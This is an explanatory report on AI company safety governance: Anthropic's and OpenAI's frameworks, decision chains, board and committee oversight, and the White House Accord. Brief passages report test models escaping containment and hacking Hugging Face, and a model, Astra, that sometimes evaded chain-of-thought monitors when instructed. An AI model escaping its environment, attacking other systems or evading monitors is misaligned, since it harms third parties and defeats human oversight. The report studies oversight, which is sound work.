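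Anthropic now sets many of its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list with target dates. Anthropic (2026) describes the roadmap as another forcing function, meant for work that requires many departments to cooperate. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive an unredacted version. The company grades its own progress, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals it has finished or changed. Five of the goals set in February 2026 were no longer on the roadmap by late October.

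| Goal | Original target | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two on time or a day late. Moved one follow-up deadline from May to September, then called that project broadly achieved, with little work on physical security |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March and sent to leadership. Decided in May not to set a further goal |
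| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as complete by 8 July |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants in its reward programme do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour follow its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with parts done |

The jailbreak goal is the most informative of these because Anthropic had said in February how it would judge success. Anthropic compared an automated system with the people who earn rewards for breaking its biological classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 cases and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the humans took weeks or months. Anthropic ran and scored the comparison itself, but a result this specific would be awkward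 to invent and fairly easy to discredit if it were false.

The retired goal shows the weakness of self-grading. Anthropic admitted that it had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also said it had stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic was candid about both, and the lack of new findings may be a good reason to stop the check. But Anthropic called the goal "retired", while an outside grader might have called it partly missed.

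The changes to the security projects are easier to defend. Anthropic moved the deadline to free people for a long list of ordinary security improvements, the kind of work Karnofsky feared ASL-3 had crowded out. A rigid requirement might have kept those people on the less useful project. The new approach is supposed to allow this flexibility, although a company could give the same explanation whenever a goal became inconvenient.

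Karnofsky expects the roadmap to influence staff nearly as well as the old commitments did, or better. He thinks staff never put the old policy above everything else, and that it worked mostly because everyone knew leadership supported a goal and people who endangered it met resistance. Embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews can still have that effect, and a realistic target may motivate people more than an impossible one. He accepts that this is an open question.

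Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version leaves almost no meaningful commitments about whether to release a model. He has a point, because launch conditions were supposed to bring safety to executives' attention, and missing a roadmap date doesn't require Anthropic to delay any model. Somebody may have to explain the missed date, but an executive can approve a launch that week without discussing it. Karnofsky's reply works better for the staff who do the safety work than for the people who decide when to release.

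Williams and Freund were also critical at first, particularly of the loss of the pledge to pause, but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy contained an escape clause in case competitors were less careful. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also suggest measures Anthropic could have added fairly easily, such as minimum staffing for roadmap goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. Requiring board approval would have restored a launch condition that the company could meet.

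### A threshold declared before a share sale

Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggered drastic consequences. The threshold for automating AI research soon tested that prediction. Under the revised policy, Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes that AI has helped double the baseline pace of progress, or expects that it will. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

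In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR, which reviewed an unredacted version of the report, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The estimate is so close to the threshold that a small change in method could change the conclusion.

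Anthropic then revised its position in the documents for its stock-market listing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the same filing set the price range for the shares. The company declared that it had met the threshold when bad news could be expensive, as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument.

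Anthropic's lawyers may have had more influence on the declaration than its safety policy did, because a company that sells shares can face legal claims if it misleads investors about a risk. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, which fits this explanation somewhat better. The declaration also required less of Anthropic than it would have under the old policy. According to Williams and Freund, reaching this threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant roadmap goals, and Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

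Anthropic had released its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, the day before the declaration. It considered the model to be below the threshold but described that assessment as uncertain. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay in the first stage of training the company's next model, from November to January, so that it could meet higher safety and security standards. Management chose to make safety a condition of going ahead, since the threshold commitment that Williams and Freund describe did not require a delay.

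## Named officers, committees and reporting lines

As chief executive, Amodei could delay a training run, but an employee who runs biology tests has to get a worrying result to someone with that authority. Suppose testers at Anthropic and OpenAI find that an unreleased model could help a team of trained scientists develop a new biological weapon. Both companies have a threshold for roughly this ability and have published how such a finding should reach the people who decide.

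### From the testers to the decision at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 8 July 2026, staff experts assess the dangers of the company's models and draft a Risk Report on those dangers and whether the benefits justify them. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods or missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The colleagues' comments go to the decision-makers with the report, so its drafters can't withhold objections.

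The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with training or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report, the comments and the decision only afterwards, but they must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies' models already pose.

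If the testers are right, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early, but it does not promise to stop.

Anthropic gives no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. The officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models, which suggests that a refusal would block a launch, but the policy does not explicitly grant a veto. It also does not specify who appoints the officer or who can remove them. If the chief executive can do both, an officer who refuses to approve a launch is defying the person who can remove them.

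The timing is also loose, because Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each launch. The report must cover a model that only employees use if the model brings much greater risks of sabotage or automated research, but not if it brings only biological danger. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model, but it has set out the round of comments and the joint approval only for Risk Reports. The clearest safeguard for the testers' result before launch is therefore the officer's general duty to approve releases, and Anthropic has published much less about how that works.

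### Advice and decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts a committee between the testers and the decision. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI sets scores in advance that would suggest a model has reached a threshold, but the group weighs all the evidence and isn't bound by those scores. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as a laboratory study or tests by outsiders.

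A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers how the harm could happen, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger protections.

All of this is advice to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision. That person may accept the remaining risk and launch, although the board can reverse the decision. On paper, the testers' finding would have more drastic consequences than at Anthropic, because it would probably put the model at OpenAI's Critical level, where the company promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But leadership can overrule the group's finding that a model is at that level, as it can any other recommendation.

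Anthropic's chief executive must take part in the decision, whereas OpenAI's can delegate it, and the framework does not require the company to name the delegate. In the earlier model of an executive's choice, having to sign personally gave the executive more to lose by breaking a promise. Delegation could remove that deterrent for the chief executive.

The advisers also depend on the person they advise. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can renew the members' one-year terms, so someone who keeps recommending delays may not be asked back. The membership rules don't exclude a leader whose own department wants the launch. Under the framework, the group is also supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible engineering advice, but it leads the advisers to consider disruption to the product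 before leadership has raised it.

One clause allows leadership to decide without the group. OpenAI explains it by saying that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by prolonging debate. The clause could serve safety, because leaders can halt a dangerous model without waiting for a committee to meet. But OpenAI does not require an emergency or written reasons, and it gives the group no right to review the decision later. The framework already has a separate fast track for urgent risks, so the clause mainly matters in ordinary cases. A leader who expected an unwelcome recommendation could use it to decide before the group makes one. Even if no leader ever does, the group knows that it could lose its say if its review is slow.

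### The advisory group in 2026

OpenAI has cited the group's judgement to defend a disputed launch. In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that the company had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown that ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the advisory group, had confirmed this.

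The phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the list of safeguards beside it calls for protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use without repeating the condition. OpenAI's reading is possible. Still, when the company said that a requirement did not apply, it relied on the judgement of the same group that oversees compliance with the framework. Outsiders can't tell whether any member disagreed.

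In August, OpenAI got a real result that resembled the imagined one, though it concerned cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a new model, Astra, did so well in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first of the company's models to do so.

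So an alarming test result did interrupt work, which is better evidence than any description of a committee. But The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. In July the company had broken up its Preparedness team, the staff most closely associated with such findings. Senior people in existing teams took over the work, one responsible for biological risk and another for cyber risk, and no single team now has a full view of the risks. The advisory group may be the first place where results from both fields are considered together. If so, the company depends more on the group's members now that the staff work behind them is divided among teams.

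OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. Each review gives somebody another chance to object, but the advisory group's part in them is vague. The post says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, whereas the 2025 framework makes it responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope. The wording may be looser because there are now too many reviews for one committee, but it would also let staff bypass the group.

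Earlier reviews could matter because a model can do harm before anyone decides whether to launch it. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped their closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". The steps in the 2025 framework lead mainly to decisions about deployment, but this attack happened during testing.

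### Owning a risk, challenging it and auditing it

The owner of a risk is the person who decides to take it and answers for the result. In an AI company, that is usually the person who approves the launch. A challenger questions the decision before it is final. An auditor later checks whether the owner followed the rules and the challenger asked serious questions.

A made-up example shows why companies separate the jobs of owner, challenger and auditor. Suppose anyone who examines a test report has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If the owner and an independent challenger both examine it, the chance that both miss the flaw is 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If an independent auditor also examines it later, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. If one person does all three jobs, the chance stays close to 30%, since people tend to repeat their own mistakes. For colleagues who read the same report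 and share a boss, the chance is somewhere in between.

People who check their own decisions have a reason not to find anything wrong. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both makes decisions and checks them. The officer approves launches alongside the chief executive, but also interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy, oversees whether its implementation gets enough resources, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, and receives reports of breaches. In a dispute like the one over insiders and the ASL-3 security standard, the officer could choose the narrower reading, approve a launch based on it, and then receive the complaint from an engineer who thought that reading was wrong.

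There is still a good argument for giving Anthropic's officer a part in the decision, because a chief executive can ignore an officer who only gives advice. OpenAI separates advice from decisions more cleanly, so its advisers can't stop anything. Even there the separation is incomplete, because the advisory group also oversees compliance with the framework. If unresolved objections automatically went to the board, a challenger could influence a decision without sharing responsibility for it, but neither framework provides for that.

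Auditing is the least developed of the three jobs. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but doesn't specify who conducts them. It also promises an outside review about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were sound. After discovering several lapses in the policy's first year, Anthropic concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

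OpenAI wrote a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It provides for continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether the people who manage risk follow that framework. These reviews are closer to an audit, although lawyers who may later have to defend the company are not the ideal people to declare it in breach. The document refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment.

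### How twelve frameworks score

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their arrangements more fully than most competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one under the Seoul commitments. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, and based their criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

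Researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher made the initial assessment of the governance criteria and another assessed the other three groups. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

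| Company | Overall | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is the score an imaginary company would get if, for each criterion, it copied the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks. It is 55 percentage points above the median in governance and 22 to 33 points above it in the other groups. This may be because, as Stelling and colleagues suggest, companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still be under development. That makes the low governance scores harder to excuse, because a company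 can appoint a risk officer without new scientific methods.

Most of the companies have written down at least part of how they make go/no-go decisions, but far fewer have given anyone the job of questioning or checking those decisions. Ten of the twelve frameworks score at least 50% for their go/no-go protocols, where 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. The median score is 0% both for an executive risk officer and for a management risk committee, a group of executives who weigh risks across departments. Seven companies score 0% on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also often could not tell who had the final say or a veto.

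Anthropic scores 75% for its risk officer and is the only company to describe such a post in detail. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scores 25%, as do Microsoft and Cohere. Each mentions a related role but doesn't describe it fully, so a reader could not trace a test result through these companies as Anthropic's policy allows. G42 and Microsoft do better on governance as a whole, ranking second and fourth. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Advice from the people who later did the scoring may explain some of G42's lead.

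The scores measure only what companies have written down, so a company with a strict internal audit that its framework never mentions would still get 0%. Large listed companies usually have auditors for their finances, so for some of the seven the zero may mean only that nobody has written down whether those auditors look at AI safety. The scores can also overstate what a company does. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The scores don't measure how good a described process is. They also depend on judgment, and another reader might have given 25% where these researchers gave 50%.

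The criteria are also ambitious because Stelling and colleagues wanted to compare a young industry with much older ones, so a score of 34% is not equivalent to a failing exam mark. Several of the frameworks have changed since the study. It assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, though it has kept the officer who earned it the 75% score. OpenAI published its companion document in May.

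### Reporting a breach past the executive concerned

Testers need another way to report a bad result if a manager keeps it from the people who should see it. Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the company must also offer them at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director.

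Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, keep a record and protect the people who make them. It tells the board every quarter about the reports it has received, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it tells the board promptly. It also promises that non-disparagement clauses, which bar staff from criticising their employer, will not prevent them from raising safety concerns.

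In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This could be important because many problems begin as doubts about what a rule means, and few people want to accuse a senior colleague when they are unsure.

The policy makes no similar exception for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision on launches. An employee could take such a complaint to the officer or another executive, but either may well work for the chief executive. The directors should eventually learn of it through the quarterly updates, if whoever prepares them describes it fairly.

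The equivalent passage in OpenAI's framework is much shorter. Any employee can raise a concern under a separate Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate concerns and correct any problems it confirms. The framework itself does not specify who receives concerns, provide for complaints about members of the advisory group or leadership, or require anyone to inform the board.

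Staff can report a breach only if they know enough to recognise one. Anthropic sends its final Risk Reports unredacted to at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version to everyone with regular clearance. OpenAI employees can get a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation only by requesting it, with limits for highly sensitive information.

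## What reaches the board and what the board can do

Directors know far less about a new model than the people who test it, and most of what they know comes from the executives they oversee. What they can do about a launch depends on which of three powers they have. The first is to receive reports, which contain whatever management chose to include. The second is to question management, such as by asking for missing results, hiring an outside expert or talking to testers without a manager in the room. The third is to reverse a decision, by delaying a release or, as a last resort, dismissing the chief executive. Only the third lets directors stop a launch, and they have no reason to use it if the bad results never reach them.

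### OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four directors made the decision: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, so investors could not vote them out, and they had more formal freedom to act than most directors have.

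The dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

Both sides have given accounts of what the directors knew. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Altman, Keach Hagey writes that he told directors at a board meeting in late 2022 that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved one. According to Hagey, the directors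 also learned that Microsoft had tested an unreleased product in India without the panel's approval, but only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, replied to the former directors in *The Economist*. They wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of dealings with him, and described ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had been available for months. On that account, the lack of advance notice looks less like concealment, since hardly anyone at OpenAI expected the product to matter so much.

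The new board also received a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that they had acted without a full inquiry, advance warning to the people most affected, or a chance for Altman to respond. OpenAI didn't publish the review itself, so outsiders can't check the summary against it.

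The finding about safety is narrower than it sounds, because directors who can't rely on what a chief executive tells them about safety approvals can't oversee safety, even if every product so far has been harmless. A director can learn a lot by asking for the paperwork, as Toner did about the three additions, but a board can also miss a lot, as the hallway conversation shows. The directors had the legal authority to reverse a decision and used it, but they had not prepared anyone else to accept the result. A board that hopes to overrule a popular chief executive needs an explanation that will convince staff and investors, and this board gave hardly any explanation.

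Nobody involved has suggested that the dispute was about the commitments OpenAI had made at the White House four months earlier. It is evidence about the limits of directors' power, and only indirect evidence about how voluntary commitments influence boards.

### A committee that can halt a release

In May 2024 the rebuilt board formed a Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI (2024), it would make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Altman. He would therefore be advising directors on his own decisions. Peters reports in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that the committee became independent in September, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. Company leaders would brief it on safety tests for major releases, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

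OpenAI could still have changed this whenever it liked. That became harder in October 2025, when the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan, and each obtained commitments in return for not objecting. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

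The committee has firmer legal support than a voluntary commitment normally provides. A court in San Francisco can hear disputes about the memorandum, neither party can end it alone, and OpenAI must give the state advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework through a much less formal process. But enforcing the memorandum in court could protect the committee's right to reject models without causing it to reject any particular one.

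The committee's access to information is also better than most boards'. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything the company's directors receive, plus any further safety information they get. But if management leaves a result out of the directors' papers, it may be missing from his too. Another clause could help, because it lets the nonprofit call on the company's employees, research and models where it reasonably needs them, and lets the nonprofit's board decide if the two disagree about what it needs. A determined committee could presumably use this clause to have its own tests run, though OpenAI has not reported that the committee has done so.

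Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the original plan, called the outcome "a substantial improvement" in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but still considered it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. One remaining problem was that the nonprofit's board could dismiss the company's directors, but the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter, so the nonprofit's directors would have been dismissing themselves.

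The states asked for somewhat more separation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment that within a year at least two directors, including Kolter, would sit only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and the committee, with a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board, which appears to satisfy Delaware. California's memorandum, however, calls for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which, read literally, means someone who was already on it in October 2025.

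Until 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he has since evaluated advanced models for the US government. He can interpret a test report without an executive's help. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated a 4% risk over the next year, and 15% over three years, of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He stressed that these were personal estimates. Few companies appoint a director who has just published such doubts. He has one vote on a committee that UNB earlier described as having four members.

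### How a warning reaches OpenAI's directors

Christiano also wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee has given them little evidence to judge. OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra in August 2026 and released the model on 3 September, after deciding that its safeguards were sufficient. Neither OpenAI's account of those delays nor its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions the board or the committee. Citing the news site TechCrunch, Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views. The committee may have demanded the delays, approved management's proposals,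 or only asked a few questions.

The launch-day overview shows what the committee could have asked about. Astra kept within its authorised limits better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour, and when testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A director might reasonably ask how much of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour came from monitors it could evade. OpenAI answers that the evasion occurred mostly under instruction. The committee exists to review judgements such as whether that answer is good enough for a release.

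Some warnings seem to have stopped below the board. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report about emails from two employees to top executives. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. Months later, models under test broke out and attacked Hugging Face. The quoted passage does not mention whether any director saw the emails. If the same executives also brief the committee, they decide whether directors hear about objections to the executives' own schedule.

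Many warnings can be lost even when each manager passes on most of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning has to pass through three managers to reach a director, and each independently passes it on with a probability of 80%. It arrives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. If testers could also go directly to a director, and did so for half of the warnings the managers blocked, about 76% would arrive. The managers in this example block warnings because they are busy or think the problem is under control, not because they are especially secretive.

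In October 2026 three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, publicly tried to reach the committee. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that they addressed a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, while KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the recipients as OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor what models do. Korbak said he had been raising concerns about monitoring for months and believed OpenAI had fired him for it.

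OpenAI denies that. In a statement on X, it said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, that it agreed with their recommendations, and that it remained committed to outside evaluators. Korbak replied that talking to METR, the outside investigator, had been his job. The public evidence does not show who is right. If the letter was meant for the directors, it reached them after its authors had lost their access to the company, and it was also public on X. The three also warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking. If so, the committee will learn less from staff unless its members go and ask them, even if OpenAI had good reasons for the firings.

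### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic regularly gives its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust information, but usually too late to influence the decision it concerns. Except in the one case where the board must approve a Risk Report, both normally see the report only after management has acted on it. The directors can still overrule management, as any board can. But withdrawing a model that customers already use is harder than postponing its launch, and a director who objects late has to argue that the danger justifies the disruption.

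The trustees depended even more on what management told them before version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 29 April 2026. Under that version, they can request an external review of a Risk Report, and the company must brief them regularly. Anthropic also needs their approval for its choice of external reviewers, so it can't pick a sympathetic one on its own.

These powers let the trustees question management more effectively, but don't let them reverse its decisions. Suppose an outside reviewer told them that the safeguards on a released model were much weaker than stated in the Risk Report. They could take the review to the board and argue for restrictions. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones the trust elects, but a new vote might take weeks because the new directors would have to study the problem first, and the model would probably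 stay on sale meanwhile. The threat of replacement could be enough to change the directors' minds, since they would be unwise to ignore an independent review when the trustees who have it can replace them.

The trustees' new powers are also less secure than those of OpenAI's committee. They come from a policy that Anthropic has revised repeatedly, while the committee's powers come from an agreement with a state. The trust's power to elect directors is much harder to take away because it is part of Anthropic's corporate structure. OpenAI's committee has the stronger power to stop a release, but Anthropic's trustees have a clearer way to get an opinion that management did not write. Neither body has publicly reported using these powers against management's wishes.

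### Google, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about the boards of the other large developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored below the median for risk governance in SaferAI's comparison of frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework refers risk decisions to internal councils. In 2024, shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent, voted on a proposal to add AI oversight to the charter of the board's audit and compliance committee. Management opposed it, and it failed, as most such proposals do at Alphabet, where the two founders together hold a majority of the votes.

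Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls a majority of the shareholder votes. His directors can ask for any report they like, but to delay a model they would in practice need to persuade him. An independent committee could help by giving him arguments he had not heard from his staff, but it could hardly overrule him for long.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk also runs, so its safety has to compete for directors' time with rockets and satellites. That isn't necessarily bad for AI safety, because a company that launches people into orbit ought to know how to investigate failures. There is just very little public evidence of what its directors hear about the models. The same goes for Alphabet and Meta, whose directors may well discuss AI risk at length in meetings whose minutes nobody outside will read.

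### The White House Accord

All three companies promised in September 2026 to involve their directors. Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

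The Accord calls for four layers of control:

1. Staff monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They watch particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
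4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording, under which the committee is to "oversee and receive reports from" the staff who run the controls and the internal and external auditors, and "ensure any issues identified are remediated". Neither the 2023 White House pledge nor the Seoul commitments required anything of directors. They are now supposed to hear from auditors as well as executives, which would partly solve the problem of warnings reaching management but not the board.

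The Accord is much weaker on what directors may do next. It doesn't give the committee the power to delay a release, so a company could start selling a model while engineers were still fixing a serious problem found in an audit. "Independent" could mean only that the committee's members are not employees, or also that they have no ties to the founder. A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) classifies the document as corporate self-policing. Business Standard points out that the Accord also doesn't create a common auditor or a single way of testing models, so reports to different boards may not be comparable.

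Compared with what OpenAI and Anthropic already have, the Accord mainly strengthens the flow of reports:

| Body | What it receives | How it can question management | What it can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Briefings from company leaders on major releases; its chair also gets the company board's papers | The chair attends company board meetings; the nonprofit can call on company staff and models | Can halt a release |
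| Anthropic's board | Risk Reports, usually after the decision; quarterly updates on reported breaches | Has a safety and risk committee | Can overrule management; must approve in advance only in one case |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports and regular briefings | Can request an outside review and approves the reviewers | Nothing directly, but can replace most of the directors |
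| Board committees under the Accord | Reports from staff and from internal and external auditors | Left to each company | Should ensure that problems are fixed; no stated power over releases |

On 3 December 2026, members of the government's AI task force met the signatories to set deadlines. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. By then they are also to announce how they will implement controls on their models' behaviour, and by 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the Accord.

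None of these dates has arrived, so they are evidence only of plans. The promise about directors is the least binding, because the company only aims to hold the meeting. An auditor hired on 31 December is unlikely to finish an audit within a month, so the directors' first review will probably rest on what management tells them.

OpenAI and Anthropic could comply quite easily by designating committees they already have. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit rather than the company's own board, so OpenAI would first have to decide whether it counts. The directors of Google, Meta and SpaceX may have to create a new committee, so the Accord could make more difference at those companies. A change to a launch after an auditor's criticism would be much better evidence of that difference than a list of committee members, which would be modest evidence.

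### When directors can be liable for not knowing

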